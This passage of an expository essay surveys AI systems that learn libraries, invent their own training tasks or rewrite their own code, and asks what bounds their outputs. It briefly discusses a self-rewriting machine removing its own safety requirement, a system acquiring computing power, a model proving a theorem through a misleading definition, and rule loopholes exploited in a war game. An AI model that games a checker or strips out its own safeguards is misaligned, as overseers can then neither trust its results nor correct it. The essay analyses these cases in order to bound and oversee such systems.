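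In one case, DreamCoder had solved two tasks: doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. The two programs looked different, but both could be rewritten to share a piece, which programmers call *map*, that applies some operation to each item of a list. To find it, DreamCoder considered about 10<sup>14</sup> rewritten forms, which it stored compactly by sharing their common parts.

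The system adds a routine to its library if doing so makes the whole collection shorter, counting the routine's own definition. As a simplified example, suppose there are ten equally likely primitives, so each step in a program takes log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to write down. A twelve-step program then takes about 40 bits. If the program is one four-step routine repeated three times, the definition takes 13 bits and the three calls, now chosen from eleven items, take about 10. The total falls to 24 bits, so the system adds the routine. If the routine occurred only once, the total would rise to about 44 bits and the system would leave it out.

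DreamCoder built its sorting program from simpler routines. It first learned *filter*, which keeps only certain items in a list. It used *filter* to find the largest number, used that to find the *n*th largest, and then sorted a list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. The finished program has five calls to the library.

### Nothing new to express, but more within reach

Each routine is shorthand for earlier code, so replacing routines with their definitions eventually leaves only primitives. When Ellis and colleagues expanded the sorting program this way, they got 32 calls to primitives. This long version does the same thing as the short one, so the starting language could already express it. They estimate that a brute-force search would have needed more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find the long version, whereas DreamCoder found the short one in under ten minutes.

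The twelve-step program shows why the gain is so large. With ten equally likely primitives, a random choice of twelve steps produces it with probability

(1/10)<sup>12</sup> = 10<sup>−12</sup>.

Once the four-step routine has a name, there are eleven items to choose from and only three choices to make, so the probability of producing it in three choices is

(1/11)<sup>3</sup> = 1/1,331.

One of the methods that Ellis and colleagues used for comparison tested up to 400 million programs in a day. At that speed, testing all 10<sup>12</sup> twelve-step programs would take nearly seven years, and testing the 1,331 three-call programs would take less than a second.

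Naming a routine also has a drawback, because every choice now has one more option. Suppose a search tries the shortest programs first and has time for 111,111,110 attempts, exactly enough for every program of up to eight primitives. With the routine added as an eleventh item, the same number of attempts covers every program of up to seven calls, some of which expand to 28 steps, but only 42 per cent of those with eight calls. The search can no longer reach at least ten million eight-step programs that it reached before. In DreamCoder, the neural network reduces this problem by steering the search away from unlikely options.

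DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Given numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned 93 per cent of them after eight cycles. It started with arithmetic and basic list operations, and from these it built routines for adding vectors and for laws in which a force weakens with the square of distance. Every formula written with these routines still expands into arithmetic and list operations, although to an observer the system seems to have invented a new language for physics.

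When a system adds routines to its own library, a limit stays as strict as it was only if it applies to the code after those routines are expanded into primitives. If the primitives can't open a file, no routine built from them can either, however many layers the library has. But a limit of twelve calls allows more work as the library grows. At first it allows at most twelve primitive steps, but if the library gains a four-step routine it allows 48, and if it gains a routine that calls that one four times it allows 192. A designer who wants to limit the work a program does has to count steps after expansion or while the program runs.

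The guarantee about files also depends on where new routines come from. If somebody adds an operation that reads a file, no combination of the old primitives can replace it, so the addition changes what the system can express. The same distinction between combining old primitives and adding new ones applies to the skill libraries that some self-modifying agents keep.

### Definitions in proofs

Mathematicians name things for the same reason. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program called the kernel can check. If someone defines "even" in Lean as "equal to twice some whole number", any statement that uses the word has a longer equivalent without it. If the definition helps to prove a statement that doesn't mention evenness, that statement can also be proved without the definition. Logicians call such a definition eliminable, because the new word can always be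 replaced, and conservative, because it adds no theorems in the old vocabulary.

A proof with all its definitions expanded may be too long for anyone to write. Suppose each of 30 definitions uses the previous one twice. Expanding the last definition gives 2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824 copies of the original expression. Definitions therefore make it practical to write proofs that would otherwise be too long, but they don't change which of the old statements are provable. Lean also lets users introduce new types of object, which are not always abbreviations, but the kernel accepts them only if they follow rules fixed in advance.

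If someone adds "1 = 2" as an axiom in Lean, every statement becomes provable. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can check whether its proof used any beyond the standard ones.

In 2026, language models write Lean proofs too, and they can introduce their own definitions. The kernel checks these in the same way as a mathematician's. If the standard axioms are consistent and the kernel has no bugs, it will never accept a model's proof of 1 = 2 that uses only those axioms. This bound is informative, and it holds whether the model copied its ideas or invented a new branch of mathematics. It is another imposed bound, since the kernel checks the model's proofs before anyone relies on them.

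The kernel can't check whether a definition matches its name. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. But if a model defines "prime" so that it includes every odd number, it can easily prove a theorem that reads "there are infinitely many twin primes". Under that definition, the theorem means only that infinitely many pairs of odd numbers differ by two. A reader therefore has to check the definitions in a theorem's statement. The reader doesn't have to check definitions used only inside the proof, because the kernel has verified that the conclusion follows.

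### Whether learning is transformation

So far, changes in representation have looked more like better exploration than like transformation. In *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, Luís Espírito Santo, Geraint Wiggins and Amílcar Cardoso take nearly the opposite view of learning. They draw on formal learning theory, which grew out of Gold's game of identifying a language from examples.

They illustrate this with a record shop where a customer wants "grey music", a genre the assistant has never heard of. She names songs that belong to it, beginning with "Le Freak" by Chic, and after each one the assistant may revise his idea of the genre. He never learns whether his idea is exactly right, and the customer can't be sure of it from any finite number of songs he suggests.

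In the formal version, the learner M is a function. Its input is the sequence of artefacts seen so far, σ, and its output is a program that defines a set of artefacts. That set is the conceptual space as the learner currently conceives it. A new artefact α is transformative for the learner if adding it changes the program:

M(σ) ≠ M(σ followed by α)

An artefact is novel if it does not already occur in σ. The three researchers prove that neither novelty nor transformation implies the other. An assistant who gives the same definition whatever he hears will not change it when he hears a new song. One who changes his definition after every song will change it even when the customer repeats one. But if the definition depends only on which songs the assistant has heard, and not on their order or repetition, a repeated song cannot change it, so every transformative artefact must be novel.

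The definition compares programs rather than the sets they define. If the assistant changes "disco records released before 1980" to "disco records released up to the end of 1979", the same records qualify, yet the change counts as a transformation. In one of the researchers' examples, a learner attaches a confidence score to its hypothesis. The score changes with every song, so every song counts as transformative, even when the genre stays the same. The researchers defer to later work a version of the definition that compares the sets.

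That later version would matter more for bounds, since rewording a rule doesn't let in any new artefacts. Under the current definition, almost any learning system transforms itself constantly. If a network's weights count as its hypothesis, MuZero may have transformed itself with each of its million training updates, while its joystick kept the same 18 actions. Even when the set of artefacts a hypothesis describes changes, the range of artefacts the learner can express stays the same in this theory, because all its hypotheses describe subsets of one fixed collection of possible artefacts.

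The three researchers add that transformation and well-prepared exploration can look alike, and that one can tell them apart only by choosing when exploration starts. AlphaZero's training changes its network, but its weights stay fixed while it plays a match. If exploration starts with the match, the program explores chess with fixed search rules, but if it starts before training, the program has changed those rules many times. For a bound, the starting point is when someone states it. A bound stated before training has to cover every network that training could produce, while one stated just before the match has to cover only the network that plays.

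### Who would call these systems transformational

The three tests give the following results if R means the official rules of a game, the examples a program must satisfy, or the axioms of a proof.

| System | Expression changes | Reach changes | Acceptance changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | No | Yes | No |
| MuZero | No | Yes | No |
| DreamCoder | No | Yes | No |
| Definitions in Lean | Only by abbreviation | Yes | No |
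| The record-shop assistant | No | Depends on how he searches | Yes, when his definition admits different songs |

Under Wiggins's earlier framework, the systems in the first three rows would count as changing T but not R, so they would not be transformational in Boden's sense. Luke and Cronin would probably call all of them transformational, because they define transformation as reorganising a space so that distant ideas become likely, and a good library does this. A critic who defines Go by professional style could also call AlphaGo transformational on the acceptance test, because its 37th move was outside that style. Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso's definition would include every system that revises its hypothesis as it learns.

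DreamCoder's sorting program is the hardest case for Boden's criterion, under which an idea is exploratory if the earlier rules could have generated it. The program counts as exploratory because the original primitives can express it in 32 calls, although a search using only those primitives would never have found it. A bound on a generator's outputs should likewise cover everything its rules could generate, however long the search would take. The estimate of 10<sup>72</sup> years was correct only for a search limited to the original primitives, and it no longer applied after six rounds of learning.

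## Systems that invent their own tasks

DreamCoder trains its neural network partly on tasks it makes by running random programs from its library. Other systems generate nearly all of their training tasks. Their outputs are tasks, such as obstacle courses for a simulated robot, and their outer set is everything they can express in their task language, the notation in which tasks or training environments are written. A task language may be a few numbers or a complete programming language.

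Once a program has mastered a task, more practice on it teaches the program little, so somebody has to supply a new one. A very hard task may also be learnable only after easier ones, and nobody knows in advance which. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argued for algorithms that learn by themselves how to produce general AI. He listed three things they need, and thought that one of them, a way to generate training environments automatically, was the least studied and probably the hardest. His evidence that such algorithms can work is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind, though he concedes that it needed an unfathomable amount of computation.

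The best-known systems that invent their own tasks date from before 2025, but they cover the whole range of task languages, from very narrow to nearly unlimited.

### Obstacle courses made from eight numbers

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers and builds the obstacle courses they cross. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes each course by eight numbers and a random seed. Six of the numbers set the lowest and highest stump height, gap width and step height, and the other two set the number of steps and the roughness of the ground.

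POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. Each course has its own walker, which keeps training there. At intervals, POET takes courses on which the walker already scores at least 200 points and makes new ones by slightly changing some of the numbers that define them. It keeps a new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours the most unusual ones. POET also tests regularly whether a walker from one course does better on another than that course's own walker, and if so copies it across.

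Each of the main experiment's three runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. A walker solved a course if it reached the end with at least 230 points. From separate runs that used one kind of obstacle at a time, Wang and colleagues picked courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch. On three of these courses, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle because the penalty for falling was 100 points. When the researchers stopped POET from copying walkers between courses, it solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

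Stump heights run from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.2, which gives 26 values and 351 possible ranges, including those whose two ends are equal. Gap widths run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.4, so they also have 351 possible ranges. The main runs used only stumps, gaps and roughness, so they could combine stump and gap ranges in 123,201 ways, each with some roughness and some seed. Before a run starts, it is certain that no gap will be wider than 10 units and that nothing on the course will move. Only a programmer can add a new kind of obstacle.

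The promise covers the courses but doesn't help anyone forecast how the walkers will move. One walker learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. A copy of it, training among small stumps, learned to stand and jump. POET then moved this copy back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further practice. The original crouching gait reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

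### Landscapes drawn by evolving networks

The number of new courses that POET created and solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because eight numbers allow only so much variety. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, gave the system a richer task language. A small neural network now takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, and mutations can add nodes and connections to the network. Suppose it begins with one sine node and computes

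height = 2 sin(x),

which gives rolling hills. A mutation that adds another node might change this to

height = 2 sin(x) + 0.3 sin(10x),

and the hills are then covered in small bumps. The networks can keep growing, so in theory they can draw any landscape at any resolution.

The number of possible tasks no longer has a fixed limit, but the language still excludes many tasks. The network returns one height for each position, so the ground can never overhang or contain a tunnel, and a course can't include a door or a moving platform. A language that can express infinitely many tasks may still provide an informative bound on what the system can generate.

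The old way of measuring novelty compared the eight numbers, so it no longer applied. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a test based on how a course ranks the walkers. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, where C does badly because it walks with one leg raised. The test converts these ranks to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course full of stumps the raised leg is useful, so the order is C, A, B and the three scores become 0 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.5 for C. The distance between the two courses is

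√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.2.

If the walkers rank in the same order on two courses, the distance between those courses is zero, even if they look different. A course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbours. On the original eight-number courses, using this general measure took 82 per cent more computation than using the hand-made one to produce the same variety and difficulty.

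A POET run of 60,000 iterations took about 12 days on 750 cores. The number of courses created and solved rose throughout, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations. The researchers then took 15 solved courses from five runs and tried other ways of training walkers for them, including a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in 50 stages. These methods could solve courses from early in a run but did significantly worse than POET on later ones.

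Wang and colleagues concede that even this system will eventually run out of courses that a walker can physically cross. The walker's body sets this limit, since the network could keep generating steeper cliffs forever.

### Games assembled from a grammar

DeepMind's XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world with a much more varied set of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) defines a task as a game, a world to play it in and the policies of any other players. The system generated training tasks based on the agents' performance. By DeepMind's count, each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held back for testing, and people could not solve those either.

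The successor, XLand 2.0, added production rules, which specify what happens when certain objects meet. A toy version shows how quickly such rules multiply the number of possible games. Suppose there are ten kinds of object, and each rule makes two objects that touch turn into one object of some kind or vanish. There are 55 possible pairs and 11 possible results, which gives 605 rules and about 664 billion ways to choose five of them. Every resulting game still consists of objects that touch and change, so none can include a task such as writing a letter.

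*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* used tasks generated during training, while *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) used a large pool of tasks sampled beforehand. Such a pool allows a stronger guarantee than the grammar alone, because someone could test every task in it before training and delete those that fail. The curriculum, which determines what the agent practises next, would then draw only on approved tasks.

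*ARM-FM* (2025) describes XLand-MiniGrid, a related system whose complete lists of goals and rules fit in two tables. A reader can check the lists for anything unwanted in a few minutes, without checking billions of combinations. But the lists don't show how goals and rules will interact. In one sample task, for example, a distractor object can make the goal unreachable. The other players in XLand are also harder to describe than the games, because a player's policy may be a trained network, and the grammar for games and worlds doesn't cover the network's behaviour.

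### Any computable task

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011), the oldest system in this group, has the broadest task language. A task can be any bit string that contains an identifier and a program for deciding whether a solver has succeeded. For example, a task might require the solver to read a given input and produce a given output within 1,000 steps. The designer may restrict the set of tasks or allow every computable one.

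PowerPlay searches for a new task and a change to its solver at the same time. It accepts a pair only after showing three things:

- the old solver cannot do the new task;
- the changed solver can do it;
- the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

Doing an old task faster also counts as a new task. In this version, the third condition guarantees that the system never loses a skill it has recorded. This guarantee applies only to the solver and leaves the choice of tasks open. Schmidhuber wrote that if all the parts allow arbitrary programs, "there are few limits to what POWERPLAY may do" apart from the limits of computation. He advised against running a general version on the internet, where it might control physical devices or acquire more computing power.

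The first experiments were much more modest. *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) began with tasks that consisted of labelling a point in a square as 0 or 1. In the second experiment, a network with 20 groups of four neurons moved a small viewing window over a photograph of Lugano. At each step it had 21 options: keep the window still, or move it in one of four directions by 1, 3, 9, 27 or 81 pixels. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system invented 67 different sequences of movements. Like MuZero's 18 joystick actions, these 21 options bounded what the system could do, whatever tasks it invented.

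### Environments written in Python

OMNI-EPIC uses language models to write tasks as program code. It extends *OMNI* (2023), which tackled a problem common to all such systems. A robot can learn to kick a ball to endlessly many slightly different spots, and nearly all of these tasks are pointless. Nobody has managed to define "interesting" precisely, so OMNI asks a model trained on human writing to judge. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, combined this judge with a generator that goes through the following steps:

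1. A language model reads some earlier tasks, including failures, and proposes a new one in English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
2. A language model turns the proposal into Python code for a physics simulator called PyBullet. The code sets up the scene, moves its parts, awards points and decides when an attempt is over. If it doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
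3. Another prompt asks whether the task is interesting compared with the most similar earlier ones. If not, the system discards it.
4. A robot trains on the task, and a separate piece of generated code checks whether it succeeded.

In one run of 200 iterations, Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that the robot would solve every task. The run started from three descriptions without moving objects, and the system then wrote many tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. They also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the judge rejected one more. When 50 people assessed the robot's attempts, their answers agreed with the automatic success check 72.7 per cent of the time.

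The long run is good evidence that the generator can produce varied tasks, but it isn't evidence that a robot could learn them. The shorter runs do show learning, though on a small scale.

The robot's six actions (standing still, jumping, turning either way and moving forwards or backwards) bound its behaviour in the same way, but the tasks themselves are harder to bound. The simulator limits what kinds of physics a task can contain, but the tasks are written in Python, which can also open files and contact other computers. The generated code could do either unless the machine running it blocks such operations.

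### Darwin completeness

Clune calls a task language "Darwin complete" if it can express any possible learning environment. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC falls short of this because it depends on one simulator. They suggest letting it download and modify other simulators or write new ones. Python can express any computation, so such a system could in principle create any environment that a computer can simulate.

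A system that can express an environment may still never find it. Faldor and colleagues warn that searching so many possibilities may be intractable, and that most of what the search finds may be trivial or impossible to learn. Darwin completeness concerns which environments a system can express, and the judge of interesting tasks affects which of those it finds.

By definition, a Darwin-complete language can express any environment in which an agent can learn, so it cannot exclude a learnable task merely because the task is dangerous. If a company wants to be sure that its system never creates a task that trains an agent to break into computers, the language cannot guarantee this as long as some environment can teach the skill. A limit on program length would leave a finite but enormous set, as it does for a language model's texts, and no general test can separate all the dangerous programs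 from the rest.

For the researchers, the move to code was close to transformational in Boden's sense. They enlarged the set of tasks a system could express when they replaced eight numbers with a network, and again when they wrote systems that use Python. But they made both changes before the systems ran. OMNI-EPIC writes every task in Python, so it explores a fixed space. Python could describe moving platforms from the beginning, although the first one might seem to change the rules to someone who had read only the three starting descriptions.

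A generator can therefore be purely exploratory and still have almost no useful bound, as is true of a language model that can write any text. POET is also exploratory, but its bound excludes most of the obstacles one could think of. In each of the five systems below, only the designers can change the notation, and the systems differ in what their notations exclude.

| System | What a task consists of | How many tasks | What the notation excludes |
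|---|---|---|---|
| POET (2019) | Eight numbers and a random seed | 123,201 settings for stumps and gaps in the main runs, before roughness and seeds | Gaps wider than 10 units; anything that moves |
| Enhanced POET (2020) | A network that gives the height of the ground | No fixed limit | Overhangs and tunnels; anything that moves |
| XLand 2.0 (2023) | A game, a world and other players, with production rules | A vast number, from which training uses a pool | Goals and rules outside the grammar |
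| PowerPlay (2011), general version | Bits that include a program for checking success | Every computable task | Nothing computable |
| OMNI-EPIC (2024) | Python code for one simulator | No fixed limit | Physics that the simulator can't represent |

### Narrower languages in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems often train language-model agents to use software, and several restrict the form of their tasks so that a program can check the results.

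*LegoEnv* (2026) does this most explicitly. It assembles environments from reusable pieces called atoms and writes every condition as a kind of record, a filter and a number. For example, "orders, status is refunded and customer is 17, exactly one" would hold if exactly one row in the orders table passes the filter. A program can always check such a condition by counting rows. But the language can't directly express a goal such as "write a kind reply", because counting rows doesn't measure kindness.

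*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) starts with a pool of 300 environments and chains them together, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. If every environment could follow every other, there would be 300<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.4 trillion, chains of five. The system runs each candidate in isolation and discards it if it crashes, takes more than two seconds or needs more than 400 elementary steps. Like the 100-step check on programs that must eventually stop, the time and step limits also exclude some longer tasks that might have been good.

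Other projects put the restriction elsewhere. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), the generator starts with problems that have a known solution method and gives them a new setting. One example turns the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack within a weight limit) into planning for adaptive sports. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), designers write down the permitted mutations and constraints, and a genetic algorithm applies them. This helps in bounding the outputs, because someone can examine whether each mutation could ever turn an acceptable environment into an unacceptable one.

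Two systems stay closer to free-form code. *AutoEnv* (2025) expands a theme into a structured description and then into a program with fixed slots for states, actions, rules and rewards. Almost any game fits this template, so it organises the code without excluding much. *EnvFactory* (2026) starts with no environments. Its agents propose one, write its tools and database, then run and revise it until it works. The finished environment joins the pool. Each one brings its own tools, so nobody could have listed all the tools at the start.

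### Worlds predicted by a network

A task generator doesn't have to write code. Faldor and colleagues cite Genie, a 2024 world model that generates game environments. This kind of world model is a neural network that predicts what the player will see next from the previous images and the player's action.

The outer set of such a generator is every possible sequence of pictures, which excludes very little. In a game written as code, a programmer can find the line that keeps a door locked, but in a predicted world the door stays locked only as long as the network keeps predicting a locked door. MuZero's learned model raised the same difficulty, but MuZero still played its moves in a real game, whereas here no game exists apart from the network's predictions.

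Success is also harder to check. The code for "run forward" can test whether the robot's position has passed a certain point, but a stream of pictures may contain no such number, so another model has to judge the pictures. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues found that models that interpret images were too inaccurate at judging success, so they used generated code instead. Newer models may well be more accurate, but their judgments would still be estimates. Faldor and colleagues also note that Genie doesn't train agents or adjust the difficulty to suit them, so it supplies only part of what a system like POET does.

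### Changing the language or the test

Writing a new task, changing the language tasks are written in, and changing the test for which tasks are worth keeping are three different things. In the terms used for other generators, the language fixes the outer set, and the test combines value rules with rules for what to admit.

None of these systems replaces its own task language. LegoEnv comes closest. If every attempt at a task fails, a diagnostic agent looks for the cause, and it may repair an atom, add to a pool or revise the program that builds environments. These changes alter the system's vocabulary and search rules, but the form of a condition stays the same, so the system can still check success by counting rows. EnvFactory also extends its vocabulary with each new set of tools, but it keeps the same underlying programming language.

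The tests change less than they appear to. Enhanced POET uses the same formula for novelty throughout, but a course that counts as novel at one point may not count as novel later, because the walkers and the stored courses have changed. Similarly, the instructions for OMNI-EPIC's judge stay the same, but it may reject a task that it would have accepted earlier, because it compares each proposal with a growing archive.

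XLand went further, because its training process repeatedly redefined the score it used to measure progress as the agents improved. But that score measured how agents performed across a set of evaluation tasks, not whether a task was interesting, and people had designed the procedure for revising it. Schmidhuber describes versions of PowerPlay with looser tests, including one that lets the solver forget a skill if its overall performance improves, but the designer chooses among them. He also suggests that the solver could propose its own next task and modification, though the proposal would have to pass the same acceptance test as any other.

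If a system could rewrite its test of interest, any bound set by the language it writes tasks in would still hold. POET couldn't generate a gap wider than 10 units, even with a different test of novelty. But a forecast of which tasks the system will produce would change a great deal. When Faldor and colleagues removed the request for interesting tasks from OMNI-EPIC, its tasks became significantly less varied. A system with a very broad language depends heavily on its test of interest to keep it on useful tasks, and that test is applied by a language model, which can be wrong.

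## Systems that rewrite their own code or heuristics

A few programs can edit their own rules, which makes them the clearest candidates for transformational creativity in a machine. The earliest were by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, who wrote AM for his 1976 doctoral thesis and then a successor called EURISKO. The most recent ones edit the code of agents built on language models.

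### How AM got from sets to numbers

AM (Automated Mathematician) started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept. Another was to try a more general version of any concept with few examples. Each concept was a short piece of Lisp code, and AM made small changes to this code and tested the results.

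Ken Haase, who later rebuilt part of AM, explains its most famous step in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987). AM had a test for whether two lists are equal, and loosened it into a test for whether they are the same size. One heuristic then looked for a standard form in which any two lists of the same size would become equal. This form replaces every item with the symbol T, so a list of three songs and a list of three cities both become (T T T). Lenat named these lists "Numbers". AM went on to addition, multiplication, divisors and primes, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

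After about 200 discoveries, Lenat's program AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers. AM could add concepts but could not change its heuristics.

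### Heuristics that edit heuristics

EURISKO stores heuristics in the same format as its other concepts. Each heuristic is a record with named slots for when it applies, what it does and how much it is worth, on a scale up to 1,000. A heuristic that edits concepts can therefore edit other heuristics.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program of that name changed one of its own heuristics, H12. H12 had often been useful, and a second heuristic was to generalise anything that often succeeds. A third replaced the AND joining the tests in H12's condition with OR. The new version's condition was met much more often, but the heuristic was never really relevant. The program deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was a rule against replacing AND with OR in the condition of a heuristic.

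The program's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. EURISKO then simulated battles between fleets and turned the lessons into new design heuristics that guided its next designs. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Most players in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with huge guns, whereas EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

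Some of EURISKO's designs exploited loopholes. A hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so the program put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

EURISKO used the tournament rules to discard illegal fleets before simulating them. Its design heuristics kept changing, but if Lenat had entered the rules correctly, no fleet it simulated could cost more than a trillion credits. The organisers did not foresee the winning fleet, although it was within the bound they had written, and they changed the rules afterwards.

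### What Lisp and Lenat contributed

Lenat reviewed EURISKO's results after about every 12 hours of running, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited about 60 per cent of the Traveller win to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone.

Lenat also came to think that AM had succeeded largely because of its notation. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the Lisp code for one mathematical concept often gives another. When he made the same kind of change to heuristics written as blocks of Lisp, the results were almost always useless. So he designed a notation that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots, so that small edits usually made sense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs find.

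Other researchers were more critical. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of impressive AI work whose techniques were "somewhat obscure". Haase argued that a list of Ts was only a token, and that Lenat made it a concept of number by naming it. He granted that this objection might be merely philosophical, but thought a second fault was deeper. The heuristic that produced the lists, which AM used once, could recognise only a handful of built-in relations and could do nothing further with its own output.

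These criticisms weaken the claim that AM was creative, but they don't show that Lisp limited what AM could produce, since Lisp can express any computation. Lisp's notation affected reach, in the sense used for DreamCoder, because it affected which ideas were a few small edits away and therefore which ones a search was likely to find.

### The Gödel machine

Lenat's program judged a change by trying it out. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program, the Gödel machine, that would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who wrote formulas that refer to themselves.

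*Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which measures how well the program is doing. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, Schmidhuber explains that a part called the proof searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs. When a proof shows that running the paired program will rewrite the machine's code in a way that increases utility, the machine makes the change. It may rewrite any part of itself, and may even destroy the proof searcher.

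Each rewrite is also optimal according to the utility function, because the machine must first prove that making the change now is better than searching for another. Schmidhuber concludes in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is true of provable improvements, but a person might still try an unproved change that turns out to work.

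The proof requirement limits the machine to rewrites that increase expected utility, but it does not limit particular outputs. Suppose the drum machine's utility is applause, minus a penalty of 100 for playing two hits in a row. If a rewrite gains 5 points of applause but has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing two hits in a row, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the rewrite passes.

To rule out double hits, every rewrite would instead need a proof that the new code never plays two hits in a row and that it will apply the same requirement to all later rewrites. By induction, no version would ever play a double hit. The second condition is needed because a rewrite that removed the proof searcher could also remove the requirement. As with any proof about a real machine, the guarantee would hold only if the axioms describe the hardware correctly.

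The design has had little practical use, because most useful changes are too hard to prove useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with experiments. Their system evolves coding agents. It can change the code around an agent's language model but not the model itself. It starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each of its 80 rounds has five steps:

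1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The chance of being chosen rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. If the weight were simply the score divided by the number of children, an agent with a score of 40 and four children would have a weight of 10, and one with a score of 20 and one child would have a weight of 20. Every agent keeps some chance.
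2. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark problems. If it does well enough, it attempts more, up to 200 on one of the two benchmarks.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

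One benchmark, SWE-bench, asks agents to solve problems in existing Python projects. The other, Polyglot, has exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 problems used during evolution | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all problems | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
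| Polyglot, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the problems used to select it but 30.7 per cent on the full set. Some drop is likely whenever one picks the highest of many noisy scores. The evolved features were practical ones that let the agents view a file by line numbers instead of all at once, replace single strings, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

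Two further experiments each removed one part of the system. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose at first and then levelled off. When the system kept no archive and always edited its latest version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. In the SWE-bench run, two of the final agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

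The SWE-bench scores should be read with some caution. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Its page, *SWE-bench Verified*, describes an audit published by OpenAI in February, which found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. The first agent and its descendants used the same model on the same benchmark, so these faults don't obviously explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent. But they make it hard to say how much programming skill a score of 50 per cent represents. Polyglot is less widely used, and its problems are less likely to be in the training data.

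### Making the editing procedure editable

Several successors change different parts of this design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines, and Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while it works on a problem.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part of an agent that does the task and the part that makes the edits in a single program that can edit both. In the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people produces the instructions for each edit. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, but practice at writing poems wouldn't necessarily make an agent better at changing its own code. Adding a supervisor to improve the editing procedure wouldn't solve the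 problem, because the supervisor would itself be fixed.

In one experiment, each system had 100 rounds to get better at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and at writing reward functions, which are formulas for scoring a simulated robot's movements as it learns. The table gives median scores over five runs on tests the systems had not practised on.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
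|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
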